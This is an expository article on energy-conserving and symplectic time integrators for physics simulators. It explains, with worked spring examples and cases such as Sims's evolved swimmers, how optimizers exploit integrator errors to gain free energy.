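# Do energy-conserving integrators stop optimizers from exploiting physics simulators?

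## Simulators, time steps and integrators that conserve energy

A physics simulator is a program that computes the motion of a mechanical system such as a pendulum, a walking robot or a box of molecules. Engineers use simulators to test designs, and roboticists use them to train controllers before risking any hardware. A computer can calculate positions only at separate moments, so the simulator approximates continuous motion in small time steps and makes a small error at each one. Some of these errors change the system's energy, which can make a simulated body speed up with nothing pushing it.

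Most users of a simulator can tolerate that. It becomes a problem when a search algorithm chooses the behaviour and keeps whatever scores best. Karl Sims, who evolved virtual swimming and walking creatures in a simulator, warned in 1994 that evolving creatures will inevitably find and exploit any bug that leaks energy, including rounding errors. Since the late 1980s, numerical analysts have designed time-stepping rules that conserve energy, or come very close, by construction. These rules only partly stop a search from drawing free energy out of a simulator, and they do so under narrower conditions than the phrase "energy-conserving" suggests.

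The state of a system is the list of its positions q and momenta p (momentum is mass times velocity). Forces change the momenta, and the momenta change the positions. The integrator is the rule the simulator uses to compute the next state from the current one. Each application of the rule advances simulated time by the time step, h. An optimizer is any search that improves a score by trying behaviours or designs in the simulator, whether evolution, planning or reinforcement learning (trial-and-error training on a reward). An exploit is behaviour that scores well because of an error in the simulator and would fail in the real system.

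An optimizer meets errors that an ordinary user never sees, because it tries far more motions and keeps the one with the highest simulated score. That score is the motion's true score plus an error, so the chosen motion tends to have a large, favourable error. Someone who simulates ten ordinary motions gets mostly small errors and will probably never meet a fault that affects one motion in a million, but an optimizer that tries ten million motions should meet it about ten times. The search is also not purely random, since a motion that gains a little false energy scores slightly better than its neighbours, and the optimizer moves toward it and then toward motions that gain more. An integrator's worst error among all the motions the optimizer can reach therefore matters more than its average accuracy.

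### A mass on a spring

The simplest system that shows the difference between integrators is one mass on a spring, with no friction and no motor. Take the mass as 1 and let ω be the spring's natural frequency in radians per unit of time. The total energy, written as a function of position and momentum, is the Hamiltonian:

H = (p² + ω²q²)/2

The first term is kinetic energy and the second is the energy stored in the spring. The Hamiltonian also determines the motion, in which the position changes at the rate p and the momentum at the rate −ω²q. The true motion traces a circle on a graph of p against ωq, and the circle's squared radius is twice the energy.

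The most obvious integrator is explicit Euler, which computes both changes from the old state:

p′ = p − hω²q  
q′ = q + hp

When we substitute the new values into H, the cross terms cancel, leaving H′ = (1 + h²ω²)H. Every step therefore multiplies the energy by the same factor, which is always greater than one. Geometrically, the energy grows because each step follows the tangent to the circle, which always leads outside it. With hω = 0.1, or about 63 steps per oscillation, the factor is only 1.01, but after 1,000 steps, or about sixteen oscillations, the energy has grown about 21,000-fold and the amplitude of the mass's motion about 145-fold.

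Symplectic Euler changes one symbol. It updates the momentum first and then uses the new momentum to move the position:

p′ = p − hω²q  
q′ = q + hp′

This rule does not conserve H. It conserves a slightly different quantity, exactly:

H̃ = (p² + ω²q² − hω²pq)/2

We can check this by substituting q′ = q + hp′ into 2H̃ for the new state, which gives p′² + ω²q² + hω²qp′. When we then substitute p′ = p − hω²q, the h² terms cancel, leaving p² + ω²q² − hω²pq, which is 2H̃ for the old state.

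Because ω|pq| can never exceed (p² + ω²q²)/2, H̃ always lies between (1 − hω/2)H and (1 + hω/2)H. H̃ stays fixed, so the true energy H can never rise or fall by more than a factor of (2 + hω)/(2 − hω). At hω = 0.1 that factor is about 1.105, and the bound holds for any number of steps, ignoring rounding error. Within these limits, H oscillates, running slightly high while the mass moves outward and slightly low while it moves back, and the two errors cancel over each cycle.

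The table compares the two rules over the same stretch of simulated time, sixteen oscillations.

| hω | Steps | Energy growth, explicit Euler | Largest energy ratio, symplectic Euler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000 | about 21,000 | 1.105 |
| 0.05 | 2,000 | about 147 | 1.051 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | about 2.7 | 1.010 |
| 0.001 | 100,000 | about 1.105 | 1.001 |

Explicit Euler needs a hundred times as many steps to match the other rule over this interval, and its energy keeps growing afterwards. Smaller steps slow this growth but don't stop it. Both rules compute the force once per step, so a step takes the same amount of computation with either.

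The ratio that the bound permits grows without limit as hω approaches 2, and beyond 2 the computed motion blows up. So even here, the integrator "conserves" energy only if the time step is small enough.

Nothing in the comparison depends on the spring being linear. Hairer, in *Challenges in Geometric Numerical Integration*, ran both rules on a particle in a double well, a landscape with two valleys, using a fairly coarse step of 0.3. The explicit Euler solution spiralled outward, while the symplectic Euler solutions stayed, to all appearance, on closed curves. The explanation is a technique with the name backward error analysis. Instead of asking how far the computed states are from the true motion, it asks which altered equations of motion the computed states follow almost perfectly. For explicit Euler the altered equations have no energy function, and the bottom of each valley becomes a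 source from which motion spirals away. For symplectic Euler they do have one, the modified Hamiltonian. Hairer gives it as a series in h that begins with H, and for the spring its next term is exactly the −hω²pq/2 found above. (The full series for the spring adds up to H̃ times a constant, so both express the same conservation law.)

### What each kind of integrator conserves

A structure-preserving integrator keeps some geometric or physical property of the true motion by construction. Three kinds matter here, and they overlap.

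A symplectic integrator preserves the phase-space geometry of Hamiltonian motion. *Geometric numerical integration illustrated by the Störmer–Verlet method* (Hairer, Lubich and Wanner, 2003) explains what that means for a system with a single position q and momentum p. As the states in any patch of the (q, p) plane move, the patch may stretch and bend, but its area stays the same. With more dimensions, the sum of such areas, one for each pair of position and momentum, stays the same. Symplectic Euler is symplectic in this sense. On the spring, explicit Euler instead multiplies the area of every patch by 1 + h²ω² at each step, the same factor by which it multiplies the energy. Symplecticity does not itself require energy to be conserved, and a symplectic integrator's good energy behaviour depends on further conditions.

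Variational integrators are symplectic integrators with a particular origin. In mechanics, the path a system takes between two fixed positions makes a quantity called the action stationary, the action being kinetic minus potential energy added up over time. The usual way to build an integrator is to derive the equations of motion from this principle and then chop them into steps. A variational integrator reverses the order: it chops up the action first and derives the stepping rule from the sum. For the spring, the simplest version of this recipe gives

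qₙ₊₁ − 2qₙ + qₙ₋₁ = −h²ω²qₙ

which is the Störmer–Verlet method, the standard integrator of molecular dynamics. Symplectic Euler produces the same sequence of positions and differs only in the moment at which it reports the momentum.

The advantage of deriving an integrator from the action is that it can conserve momentum exactly. If a system behaves the same after being shifted or rotated, its linear or angular momentum is conserved, and a variational integrator that respects the symmetry keeps that momentum exact. The spring on its own has no such symmetry because one end is fixed to a wall. When Hairer and colleagues computed a planet's orbit with Störmer–Verlet, the angular momentum stayed exact and the energy had small errors but did not drift. The vector that gives the orbit's orientation, which is also constant in the true motion, drifted steadily.

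Roboticists have been slow to adopt variational integrators. In *Variational Integrators and Graph-Based Solvers for Multibody Dynamics in Maximal Coordinates*, Brüdigam, Sosnowski and colleagues (2023) say that common simulators such as MuJoCo and Bullet use integrators with unrealistic energy behaviour, and they build a variational one that handles joints, motors and contact. One reason for the slow adoption is computation time, since the simulator of a jointed robot must usually solve a nonlinear equation at every step to find the next state. *A Linear-Time Variational Integrator for Multibody Systems* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2016) presents a method that makes this computation grow linearly with the number of joints instead of cubically.

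Energy-preserving integrators go straight for H. One family uses what numerical analysts call a discrete gradient: it replaces the force by a difference quotient chosen so that the energy books balance. For a particle with potential energy U(q), the rule can be

q′ = q + h(p + p′)/2  
p′ = p − h(U(q′) − U(q))/(q′ − q)

Multiplying the second equation by (p + p′)/2 gives the change in kinetic energy on the left and exactly minus the change in potential energy on the right. The total energy therefore stays constant, up to solver and rounding error, for any shape of U and any step size. This means the step size can also vary during the simulation. *Deep Energy-Based Modeling of Discrete-Time Physics* (2019), which applies discrete gradients to learned models, counts this as an advantage over symplectic methods. However, the rule generally does not preserve the phase-space geometry.

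### Why no integrator keeps everything

In general, no fixed-step integrator can be symplectic and also conserve the momenta and the energy exactly. This result goes back to Zhong Ge and Jerrold Marsden's *Lie-Poisson Hamilton-Jacobi theory and Lie-Poisson integrators* (1988), and people often quote it without its conditions, which Cortés gives in *Energy conserving nonholonomic integrators*. The integrator must respect any symmetries the system has. Once those symmetries and their momenta are factored out, the system must have no conserved quantity left other than the energy and functions of it. Under these conditions, an integrator that is symplectic and conserves both momenta and energy computes the exact solution, up to a change in how fast time runs along it.

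*Vakonomic Fluids* (2026) gives a version of the following argument. A family of symplectic steps, one for each small h, behaves locally like the exact motion under some Hamiltonian K. If each step also keeps H constant, then K is a conserved quantity of the true system. By assumption, every such quantity is a function of H, so K is too. Motion under K therefore follows the same curves as the true motion, perhaps at a different speed.

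The spring is an example of this exception. The implicit midpoint rule, which uses the average of the old and new states in both updates, is symplectic, and on the spring it also conserves H exactly. It can do both because its computed states lie on the true circle and only their timing is wrong. At hω = 0.1, each step turns the state through 0.09992 radians, while the real spring turns through 0.1, so the computed motion is slightly slow.

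Nobody can compute exact paths for most systems, so researchers read the theorem as a prohibition on conserving both area and energy. That inference was only plausible until Tupper's *A Non-Existence Result for Hamiltonian Integrators* proved it for systems with one position and one momentum. The proof covers any integrator that evaluates the energy function and its derivatives at finitely many points per step, as practically every method in use does. Suppose such an integrator conserves both area and energy for a particle coasting on flat ground. Now add a low bump that misses every point the integrator samples. The integrator returns the same answer as before, but the real particle slows down on the bump. To conserve area and energy on the new ground as well, the integrator would have to run time at one common rate everywhere, and the bump makes that impossible. Special systems such as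 the spring are exceptions.

A designer using a fixed step therefore has to choose between symplectic-momentum integrators and energy-momentum integrators, the two classes distinguished in *Energy-preserving Variational Integrators for Forced Lagrangian Systems* (2018). Some researchers, including Cortés, let the step vary and solve for the step length that keeps the energy constant. Whether this avoids the theorem is disputed. *Is Symplectic-Energy-Momentum Integration Well-Posed?* argues that a variable-step method can be rewritten as a fixed-step method with time as an extra coordinate, where the theorem applies again.

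### The long-time energy theorem and its conditions

Since a symplectic integrator does not keep H exactly, the practical question is how far H can wander. For the Störmer–Verlet method Hairer and colleagues prove that, for any whole number N,

|H(pₙ, qₙ) − H(p₀, q₀)| ≤ Ch² + C_N hᴺt, for times t up to h⁻ᴺ

where C and C_N are constants that do not depend on h or t. The first term is the oscillating error already seen on the spring, and it does not grow. The second is a possible drift, and a large N makes it tiny. With N = 5 and h = 0.01, the drift term needs a million units of simulated time to reach the order of the first, if the two constants are of similar size. For energy functions that are analytic (smooth enough to equal their own power series), the guaranteed time grows exponentially as the step shrinks.

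The proof uses the modified Hamiltonian H̃, which was exactly constant for the spring. For most systems, the series that defines H̃ does not converge, so one has to cut it off after N terms. The truncated H̃ changes by a tiny amount at each step, of order hᴺ⁺¹, so the total change stays small for a very long time. Because H̃ stays within order h² of the true energy H, H also stays close to its initial value during that time.

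The theorem first requires a fixed energy function for the system to conserve, so it covers undriven, frictionless motion but not a robot with its motors on. The thesis *Variational Integrators* likewise states that its conservation results hold "in the absence of forcing".

The energy function must also be smooth, because C_N depends on its derivatives up to order N + 1. Those derivatives must stay bounded wherever the computed motion goes, which in practice means the motion must stay within a bounded region. Potentials that turn abruptly into a wall, as in contact between rigid bodies, do not meet these conditions.

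The time step must stay constant. In *Practical Perspectives on Symplectic Accelerated Optimization*, Duruisseaux and Leok (2022) argue that early variable-step symplectic methods performed poorly because each new step length has its own modified Hamiltonian, so no single quantity stays constant from one step to the next.

The time step must also be small compared with the period of the fastest vibration in the system. Exactly how small is unclear. Hairer simulated 100 particles with molecular forces between them, using a time step h. At h = 0.06, where hω was about 1.5 for the fastest vibrations (ω is their frequency), the energy error grew beyond the range of the chart. At h = 0.04, with hω about 1, the energy error stayed small, although the theory gives no information at that value either. Hairer writes that an explanation is still missing. An integrator can therefore behave well when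 the theorem's conditions aren't met, but nobody can rely on this when an optimizer is searching for the exceptions.

The theorem's guarantee holds for a long but finite time. Cottrell and Tupper study the unphysical energy drift that appears in long molecular-dynamics runs with Störmer–Verlet, the method the theorem covers. In their representative system, started from random configurations, the energy error behaves like a random walk whose steps are proportional to the current size of the error.

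Machines controlled by an optimizer rarely meet all of these conditions. A crude integrator is not symplectic, a motor that changes a spring's stiffness drives the system, and a foot striking the ground makes the dynamics non-smooth. A simulation can also be wrong when every condition holds. The theorem bounds the energy of a motion but not the error in its timing, so a simulated pendulum can have the right energy and be in the wrong place. The theorem also applies to the energy function written into the program, which may not match that of the real machine.

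## Sims's swimming creatures: free energy from a crude integrator

Karl Sims's virtual creatures were rectangular blocks connected by joints, with a small neural network that turned sensor readings into joint torques. The bodies and networks evolved together. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994) describes a program that tested several hundred creatures at a task, kept the most successful, and copied, combined and mutated their genes to make the next generation. For the swimming task, Sims turned gravity off, added a drag force to simulate water, and scored each creature by how fast its centre of mass travelled in a test of about ten simulated seconds.

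The first version of the simulator used a simple Euler method. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020), a collection of first-hand anecdotes with Sims among its co-authors, reports that this worked well for typical motion but that errors could build up when a creature moved faster. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, and the errors gave them free energy that drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. The anecdote doesn't give the speeds or the time step, so the explanation that follows uses an illustrative model and does not reconstruct Sims's code.

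### Why fast twitching paid

Adding drag to the earlier mass on a spring slows the mass at a rate γ times its momentum. A creature's nervous system could make a joint behave like such a spring. Sims's published creatures had sensors for their joint angles, and a connection could turn a joint's angle into an opposing torque. A stronger connection would make the spring stiffer. A spring returns exactly the energy it stores, so if the motion grows, the extra energy comes from the integrator.

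With drag, explicit Euler becomes

p′ = p − hω²q − hγp  
q′ = q + hp

Each step multiplies areas in the (q, p) plane by 1 − hγ + h²ω². As long as the mass oscillates, this is also the average factor by which its energy changes per step. The drag removes hγ and the integrator puts back h²ω², so the energy grows whenever

hω² > γ

In effect, explicit Euler adds a negative drag of size hω². With a time step h of 1/60 of a second and a drag γ of 1 per second, the two cancel at about 7.7 radians per second, a little more than one swing per second. Slower swings die away, though not as fast as they should, and faster ones grow. Doubling the frequency quadruples the negative drag, so a mutation that speeds up the twitch is likely to improve fitness, and selection can build on it.

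Small body parts helped because they can move faster. In Sims's published system, a joint's strength grew with cross-sectional area, while mass grew with volume. If every length halves, the force falls to a quarter and the mass to an eighth, so the acceleration doubles. The part also has half as far to go, so it completes a stroke in half the time. Small masses still cause this trouble in current simulators. *D-REX* (2026), which builds a simulator for teaching robots to grasp, compared explicit and symplectic Euler for estimating the masses of objects. It reports that explicit Euler is stable over a much smaller range, especially with small masses or stiff contact, and that symplectic Euler gave more accurate estimates with a modest increase in running time.

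A twitching limb moves the body forward only if it pushes harder against the water on one stroke than on the other, as a paddle does. With free energy from the integrator, a creature can push much harder than its muscles alone would allow.

### The cure and its stability limit

With the same drag, each step of symplectic Euler multiplies areas by 1 − hγ. This factor does not depend on the frequency, so there is no longer a threshold at hω² = γ. The long-time energy theorem does not cover motion with drag, but we can calculate the result directly for a linear spring. The table shows how much of the starting energy is left after one second, averaged over the swing, again with h = 1/60 and γ = 1. Implicit Euler, in the last column, computes the changes in position and velocity from the new state.

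| ω (rad/s) | True motion | Explicit Euler | Symplectic Euler | Implicit Euler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 1.94 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| 30 | 0.37 | about 290,000 | 0.36 | 0.0000007 |

A creature that twitches at 30 radians per second, or about five times a second, would therefore get an enormous amount of energy from explicit Euler and none from symplectic Euler. That is a large improvement for swapping the order of two lines of code. However, the stability limit remains. With drag, symplectic Euler becomes unstable once

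h²ω² > 4 − 2hγ

Past this point, the spring's pull over one step throws the mass farther to the other side than it was before. In the example, the limit is about 119.5 radians per second, or 19 swings per second. At 126 radians per second, the displacement nearly doubles and changes sign at every step, and the energy grows more than 2,000-fold in a tenth of a second. The drag lowers the limit slightly because the rule computes the drag from the old momentum.

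An engineer who simulates one fixed machine can choose a time step well below the limit. But an optimizer that designs the machine can raise ω by making a spring stiffer or a limb smaller. In *EvoGymCM* (2026), for example, an optimizer chooses the stiffness of a soft robot's material along with the robot's design. A controller's gain, meaning how hard it pushes back against an error, also acts as a stiffness. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that in the correction terms that keep a simulated mechanism's constraints satisfied, larger gains speed up correction but cause numerical instability if they are too large for the time step.

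Evolved creatures have triggered this kind of instability. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* describes how Taylor and Massey rebuilt Sims's system in 1999 and 2000 on a commercial physics engine, with a step of 0.05 seconds. Their joints pulled towards a desired angle, much like damped springs. They tried to limit the forces, but some creatures still evolved forces and speeds too great for the step, and errors accumulated until the body parts flew off in random directions. In the spring model, symplectic Euler with a 0.05-second step would be stable only up to about 39.5 radians per second, or about six swings per second, although the engine may have used a different integration rule.

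Taylor and Massey responded by counting the engine's warnings and stopping any creature that triggered too many or moved too fast. They expected any engine to need such checks, because evolutionary search almost inevitably finds the weak spots. The checks catch creatures that explode but would probably miss one that gained false energy slowly enough to stay under the speed threshold. With the exploding creatures stopped, that creature would have the best score.

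### Implicit methods trade one error for another

Implicit Euler has no such limit on the spring. It divides the energy by 1 + hγ + h²ω² at each step, so the energy falls whatever the stiffness or the step size. But in the table, a swing that should keep 37% of its energy after a second has lost practically all of it. *Energy-Controllable Time Integration for Elastodynamic Contact* (You, Zheng and Li, 2026) points out that the loss depends on both the time step and the material.

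Implicit Euler's energy loss makes it fairly safe against free energy, but an optimizer can still exploit the error when losing energy helps. A robot that has to land and stand still will look steadier in such a simulator than it really is. The search may also reject fast gaits that would have worked.

Implicit midpoint avoids both errors on a spring without drag, but You and colleagues write that it fails on moderately stiff nonlinear problems, such as rubbery bodies under large deformation. *SORS* (2025), a simulator for soft robots, offers a closely related method, Crank–Nicolson, which averages the forces at the old and new states, and describes it as preserving energy without numerical artifacts. That is correct for linear springs but too strong in general, because You and colleagues found Crank–Nicolson (also called the trapezoidal method) clearly less stable than their own method on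 nonlinear problems.

A-search starts from implicit Euler and adjusts the velocities until the energy matches a target that the user sets, which can range from perfect conservation to implicit Euler's heavy losses. This would cap the energy available to an optimizer, but only if the user knows what the energy should be. For a creature with muscles, that means calculating how much work the muscles have done and how much energy the water has taken away.

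### Creatures that hit themselves

Sims's creatures also reportedly exploited a bug in how the simulator handled momentum. Hayles's *The Power of Simulation* describes creatures that grew paddle-like appendages and moved by hitting themselves with them. *The cube-alife is Karl Sims'*, a mailing-list post by Witham (1997), says that creatures could gain momentum by clacking two parts together, and that this was how Sims found the bug. Neither account is first-hand. The paddle story may be a retelling of a collision bug described by Lehman and colleagues, which threw jumping creatures into the air when they struck themselves.

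The mechanism can be reconstructed in outline. When two parts of a body collide, each receives an impulse (force multiplied by time), and the two impulses are equal and opposite, so the body's total momentum does not change. If the program gets one impulse slightly wrong, so that the two differ by ε, the creature gains momentum ε at every clap, and n claps per second push it with an average force of nε.

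Conserving energy would not necessarily stop this, because the muscles supply energy for every clap and the creature may move off with no more than they spent. The motion violates conservation of momentum. If forces between the parts of an isolated body always come in equal and opposite pairs, they cancel, and a centre of mass that starts at rest stays at rest however the limbs move. A suitable variational integrator conserves total momentum exactly, provided that each muscle pushes equally on both of the parts it joins. Unlike the guarantee for energy, this one holds even while the muscles are working.

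*Simpson Variational Integrator for Nonlinear Systems* (Rojas-Quintero, Dubois and Jourdan, 2025) shows two variational integrators exactly preserving both conserved angular momenta of a spinning top. Explicit Euler generally doesn't preserve angular momentum, but for separate masses with equal and opposite forces it keeps total linear momentum exact, because the forces cancel when the updates are summed. A simulator can therefore add energy to a twitching swimmer while total linear momentum stays correct, and the paddle bug needs a separate fix in the collision code.

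A creature swims or walks by exchanging momentum with the water or ground, so its own momentum should change, and even an exact integrator won't rule out an unrealistic push. Sims's published simulator used a formula that resisted each surface according to its area and speed, and did not model the water's own movement. If such a formula is wrong, a creature may swim in a way that real water would not allow, even when the program solves the equations perfectly.

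A drag formula can also add energy. Taylor and Massey made drag grow with the square of the speed. In a one-dimensional version with drag c|p|p and time step h, a program that computes the drag from the old momentum multiplies the momentum by 1 − hc|p| at each step. Once hc|p| exceeds 2, the drag reverses the motion and leaves the part moving faster. Symplectic Euler doesn't prevent this, because the error comes from the drag term.

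A better water model can visibly change how a simulated robot swims. Lee, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Realizing Robotic Swimming with Unified Fluid-Robot Multiphysics*, derived the motion of an eel robot and the surrounding water from a single action and discretized the two together. The water in their simulator moves, and a constraint makes its speed match the robot's at the robot's surface. They used this simulator to optimize a sharp 90-degree turn and performed the turn on a real robot. When they replayed the same controls in Genesis, a robotics simulator that represented the water as particles, the simulated robot moved little to the side and did not complete the turn.

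The comparison somewhat favours their simulator, because they used it to choose the controls, but the hardware test is independent evidence. The error is also in the opposite direction to Sims's, since a search in Genesis could have rejected a manoeuvre that works. According to the paper, particle methods can struggle to keep water incompressible, a problem that depends on how the program represents the water as well as how it advances time.

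### Accuracy instead of structure

Sims's published simulator used a fourth-order Runge–Kutta–Fehlberg method, which is not structure-preserving. It evaluates the forces several times per step and combines the results so that most of the error cancels. It uses an additional evaluation to estimate the remaining error, and the program shortens the step if the estimate is too large. The program typically took one to five steps per thirtieth of a second. This method was presumably Sims's fix for the twitching, although Lehman and colleagues say only that he patched the exploits.

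It was a good repair. The twitching exploit worked because h stayed fixed while ω grew, and error control shortens h when the motion gets faster. The remaining leak is also tiny. On a spring without drag, Fehlberg's standard fourth-order formula multiplies the energy at each step by about

1 + 5(hω)⁶/936

At hω = 0.1, this gain is about five parts in a billion per step, compared with one part in a hundred for explicit Euler. A ten-second test with 600 such steps would increase the energy by about three parts in a million, which even slight drag would remove. The classical fourth-order method, RK4, has an error of similar size on the spring but loses energy, by about (hω)⁶/72 per step. Neither method's errors cancel over a full swing, so they add up in a long enough run.

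Rojas-Quintero and colleagues measured how long that takes. They simulated a frictionless double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from the end of another. Its motion is chaotic and conserves only energy. They compared RK4 with two symplectic methods, the second-order implicit midpoint method and their own fourth-order Simpson variational integrator. The Simpson method approximates the path within each step by a parabola through its start, middle and end, and sums the action with weights of 1, 4 and 1. The table gives the largest relative energy error during each run.

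| Step h (s) | Simulated time (s) | RK4 | Implicit midpoint | Simpson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 1 | 7.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.04 | 10 | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 8.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.04 | 100 | 9.6 × 10⁻³ | 8.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.04 | 10,000 | 0.29 | 8.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.01 | 1 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.01 | 10 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁸ |
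| 0.01 | 100 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁸ |

RK4 is at first much more accurate than implicit midpoint, but its error grows roughly in proportion to time while midpoint's stays constant. Interpolating between the runs shows midpoint becoming more accurate after about 8 seconds at h = 0.04, about 70 seconds at h = 0.02 and nearly 600 seconds at h = 0.01. Each halving of the step therefore multiplies the crossover time by about eight. This fits the theory, since RK4's drift per second shrinks as h⁵ and midpoint's error as h², so the crossover time grows as 1/h³.

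The Simpson method is the fairer test of structure because it has the same order of accuracy as RK4. At h = 0.01, its error is half that of RK4 after one second and about 28,000 times smaller after 10,000 seconds. However, it has to solve nonlinear equations at every step, and the table compares the methods at equal step sizes, not equal computing time. The runs have no motor or drag, and they use 64-digit arithmetic, which practically removes rounding error. They also share one starting position, whereas an optimizer would search for the position where the drift is worst.

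Sims's tests lasted about ten seconds. Over that time, with a step of 0.01 seconds, RK4's energy error on the double pendulum is about fifty times smaller than implicit midpoint's, so an accurate method with error control was a sensible choice for the swimmers. For a simulation that runs for hours without a reset, RK4 would need a much smaller step to match implicit midpoint's energy error.

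## A spring with adjustable stiffness: free energy from a symplectic integrator

The energy theorem for symplectic integrators applies to systems whose energy function never changes, but a robot's motors change it constantly. A motor adds energy to a stretched joint by stiffening it and removes energy by relaxing it. Symplectic Euler stopped the twitching swimmer from gaining energy because the model gave each joint a fixed stiffness. If the controller can change the stiffness during the motion, it can draw free energy from symplectic Euler too, even with a small time step. The machine below is an example constructed to show this, not a reported exploit.

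### The machine

Now a motor controls the stiffness ω² of the frictionless spring attached to the mass of 1. The motor sets ω² = 4 while the mass is between −a and +a, and ω² = 1 outside that range. Changing the stiffness by Δ(ω²) when the mass is at position q changes the stored energy by ½Δ(ω²)q². This is the protocol work, the energy change due to a deliberate change to the system. A simulator that scores a robot on its energy use would count this work as energy used by the motor, or as energy returned to the motor when the work is negative.

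Suppose the mass enters the central zone at −a, moving right at speed v. The motor does 3a²/2 of work to stiffen the spring, then recovers the same amount by softening it when the mass leaves at +a. The mass swings out, turns round and returns to +a, where the next half-cycle begins. In exact physics the energy stays constant between switches, so the mass returns at speed v and the motor does no net work, however many times the cycle repeats.

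Symplectic Euler conserves p² + ω²q² − hω²pq between switches instead of the true energy H. Over any stretch with constant stiffness, H therefore changes by

ΔH = (hω²/2) × (change in pq)

While the mass crosses the centre, pq goes from −av to about +av, and H rises by 4hav. Outside, pq goes from +av back to −av, and H falls by only hav because the stiffness is 1. The work done by the motor still sums to zero, so each half-cycle adds 3hav of energy that the motor did not supply. With a = v = 1 and h = 0.01, this gain is 3% of the energy of the mass and spring outside the centre, which is 1.

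The gain also builds up. If the mass lands exactly on ±a at each switch, the two conservation equations imply that its speed there rises by exactly 3ha per half-cycle. The speed goes from 1 to 1.03, then to 1.06. After 100 half-cycles it is 4, and the energy has grown from 1 to 8.5.

An optimizer that can choose the stiffness can do much better. The table shows a single half-cycle for different stiffnesses at the centre, with the same starting speed, step and switching positions.

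| ω² at the centre | hω at the centre | Energy just after stiffening | Energy before the half-cycle | Energy after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.02 | 2.5 | 1 | 1.03 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 13 | 1 | 1.27 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 50.5 | 1 | 2.48 |

In the last row hω is only 0.1, and at that value the energy of an undriven spring never varies by more than a factor of 1.105. The energy stays within that limit here too, rising about 3%, from 50.5 to 52, while the spring is stiff. But the motor added 49.5 of that energy and later removes exactly 49.5, so the whole error of 1.5 stays with a mass that started with an energy of 1. The bound limits the error relative to all the energy in the system, including energy that the motor adds only temporarily.

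On an undriven spring, this error cancels over each cycle, because H runs low while the mass moves inward and high while it moves outward. The machine stiffens the spring on the way in and softens it on the way out, so H rises more on the stiff spring than it falls on the soft one. A machine with a soft centre and stiff outer zones would lose energy instead. If the program moves the mass before updating the momentum, the error changes sign and the soft-centred machine gains energy. An optimizer can find the better design without knowing any of this, by trying both and keeping the one that scores higher.

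### Half a step between the force and the bill

The excess comes from a timing mismatch. In symplectic Euler, the momentum stored with position q is the average momentum over the step that led there, so it belongs to a moment half a step earlier. The next force update advances it to half a step after q. If the motor changes the stiffness at q, the new force therefore acts as though the change had happened half a step earlier, when the mass was hv/2 further back, but the program still calculates the work using position q.

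When the mass moves away from the centre, the motor should get back 3(a − hv/2)²/2, but the program records 3a²/2, which is too much by 3hav/2 if we ignore terms in h². When the mass comes back in, the force changes at a + hv/2, but the program calculates the motor's work for a stretch of only a, which is too little by the same amount. The two errors add up to 3hav.

Real programs check the position only once per step, so the mass has usually passed the boundary by up to hv before the motor reacts. The motor then stiffens the spring when it is stretched a little less than a, and softens it when it is stretched a little more. In exact physics, a motor that reacted this late would gain energy and the mass would lose the same amount. Under symplectic Euler, if the overshoot is equally likely to fall anywhere within a step, the mass on average loses nothing and the motor is still credited with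 3hav. The free energy now goes to the battery instead of the mass, so a reward for efficiency would count it.

A similar half-step error adds energy to physical machines. In *Stable User-Specific Haptic Rendering of the Virtual Wall*, Gillespie and Cutkosky study motorized handles that let a user feel a simulated wall. The computer samples the handle's position, calculates a spring force and holds that force until the next sample. The force is therefore too weak on the way in and too strong on the way out, so a user who pushes on the wall and lets go gets back more work than they put in. The computer also switches the wall on and off late, which adds more energy. In their simulation, a ball with no damping bounced higher and higher on such a wall. One of their remedies predicts the motion half a sample ahead. The extra energy in a real handle comes from its motors, whereas in a simulator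 it has no source.

### What time symmetry fixes

An integrator is time-symmetric if taking a step, reversing the velocity and taking another step brings the system back to where it began. *Towards time symmetric N-body integration* (2017) points out that symplecticity does not guarantee this. Symplectic Euler is symplectic but not time-symmetric, while Störmer–Verlet is both. In the usual form of Verlet, the program applies half the force update, moves the mass and then applies the other half. On a spring, this conserves

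p² + ω²q²(1 − h²ω²/4)

The momentum appears only as a square, so the error in H is the same whether the mass is moving out or in. Over a stretch of constant stiffness,

ΔH = (h²ω⁴/8) × (change in q²)

The machine starts and ends each period of constant stiffness at a distance a from the centre, so q² doesn't change and the energy gain is exactly zero. No cycle that uses only two stiffnesses can get free energy from Verlet on this spring. Verlet's energy error is always the same fraction of the net protocol work, so it is zero whenever that work is zero.

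Adding a third stiffness makes a small energy gain possible. Suppose the motor raises ω² from 1 to 4 where q² = 1, lowers it to 2 where q² = 1.2, and lowers it to 1 where q² = 0.6. The motor puts in 1.5 units of energy and gets back 1.2 and then 0.3, so it does no net work. Verlet nevertheless adds 0.15h² to the energy. At h = 0.01 that is 0.000015 per cycle, two thousand times less than the first machine gained with symplectic Euler. Almost any friction would hide a gain this small, but its sign is fixed, and an optimizer could repeat the cycle any number of times.

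Astronomers know this problem from simulations of planets and stars, even though these have no motors. *Reversible time-step adaptation for the integration of few-body systems* (2022) notes that errors cancel only if both the integrator and the orbits are time-symmetric. Energy errors in chaotic star systems therefore tend to drift even when the integrator is symplectic and chooses its steps symmetrically.

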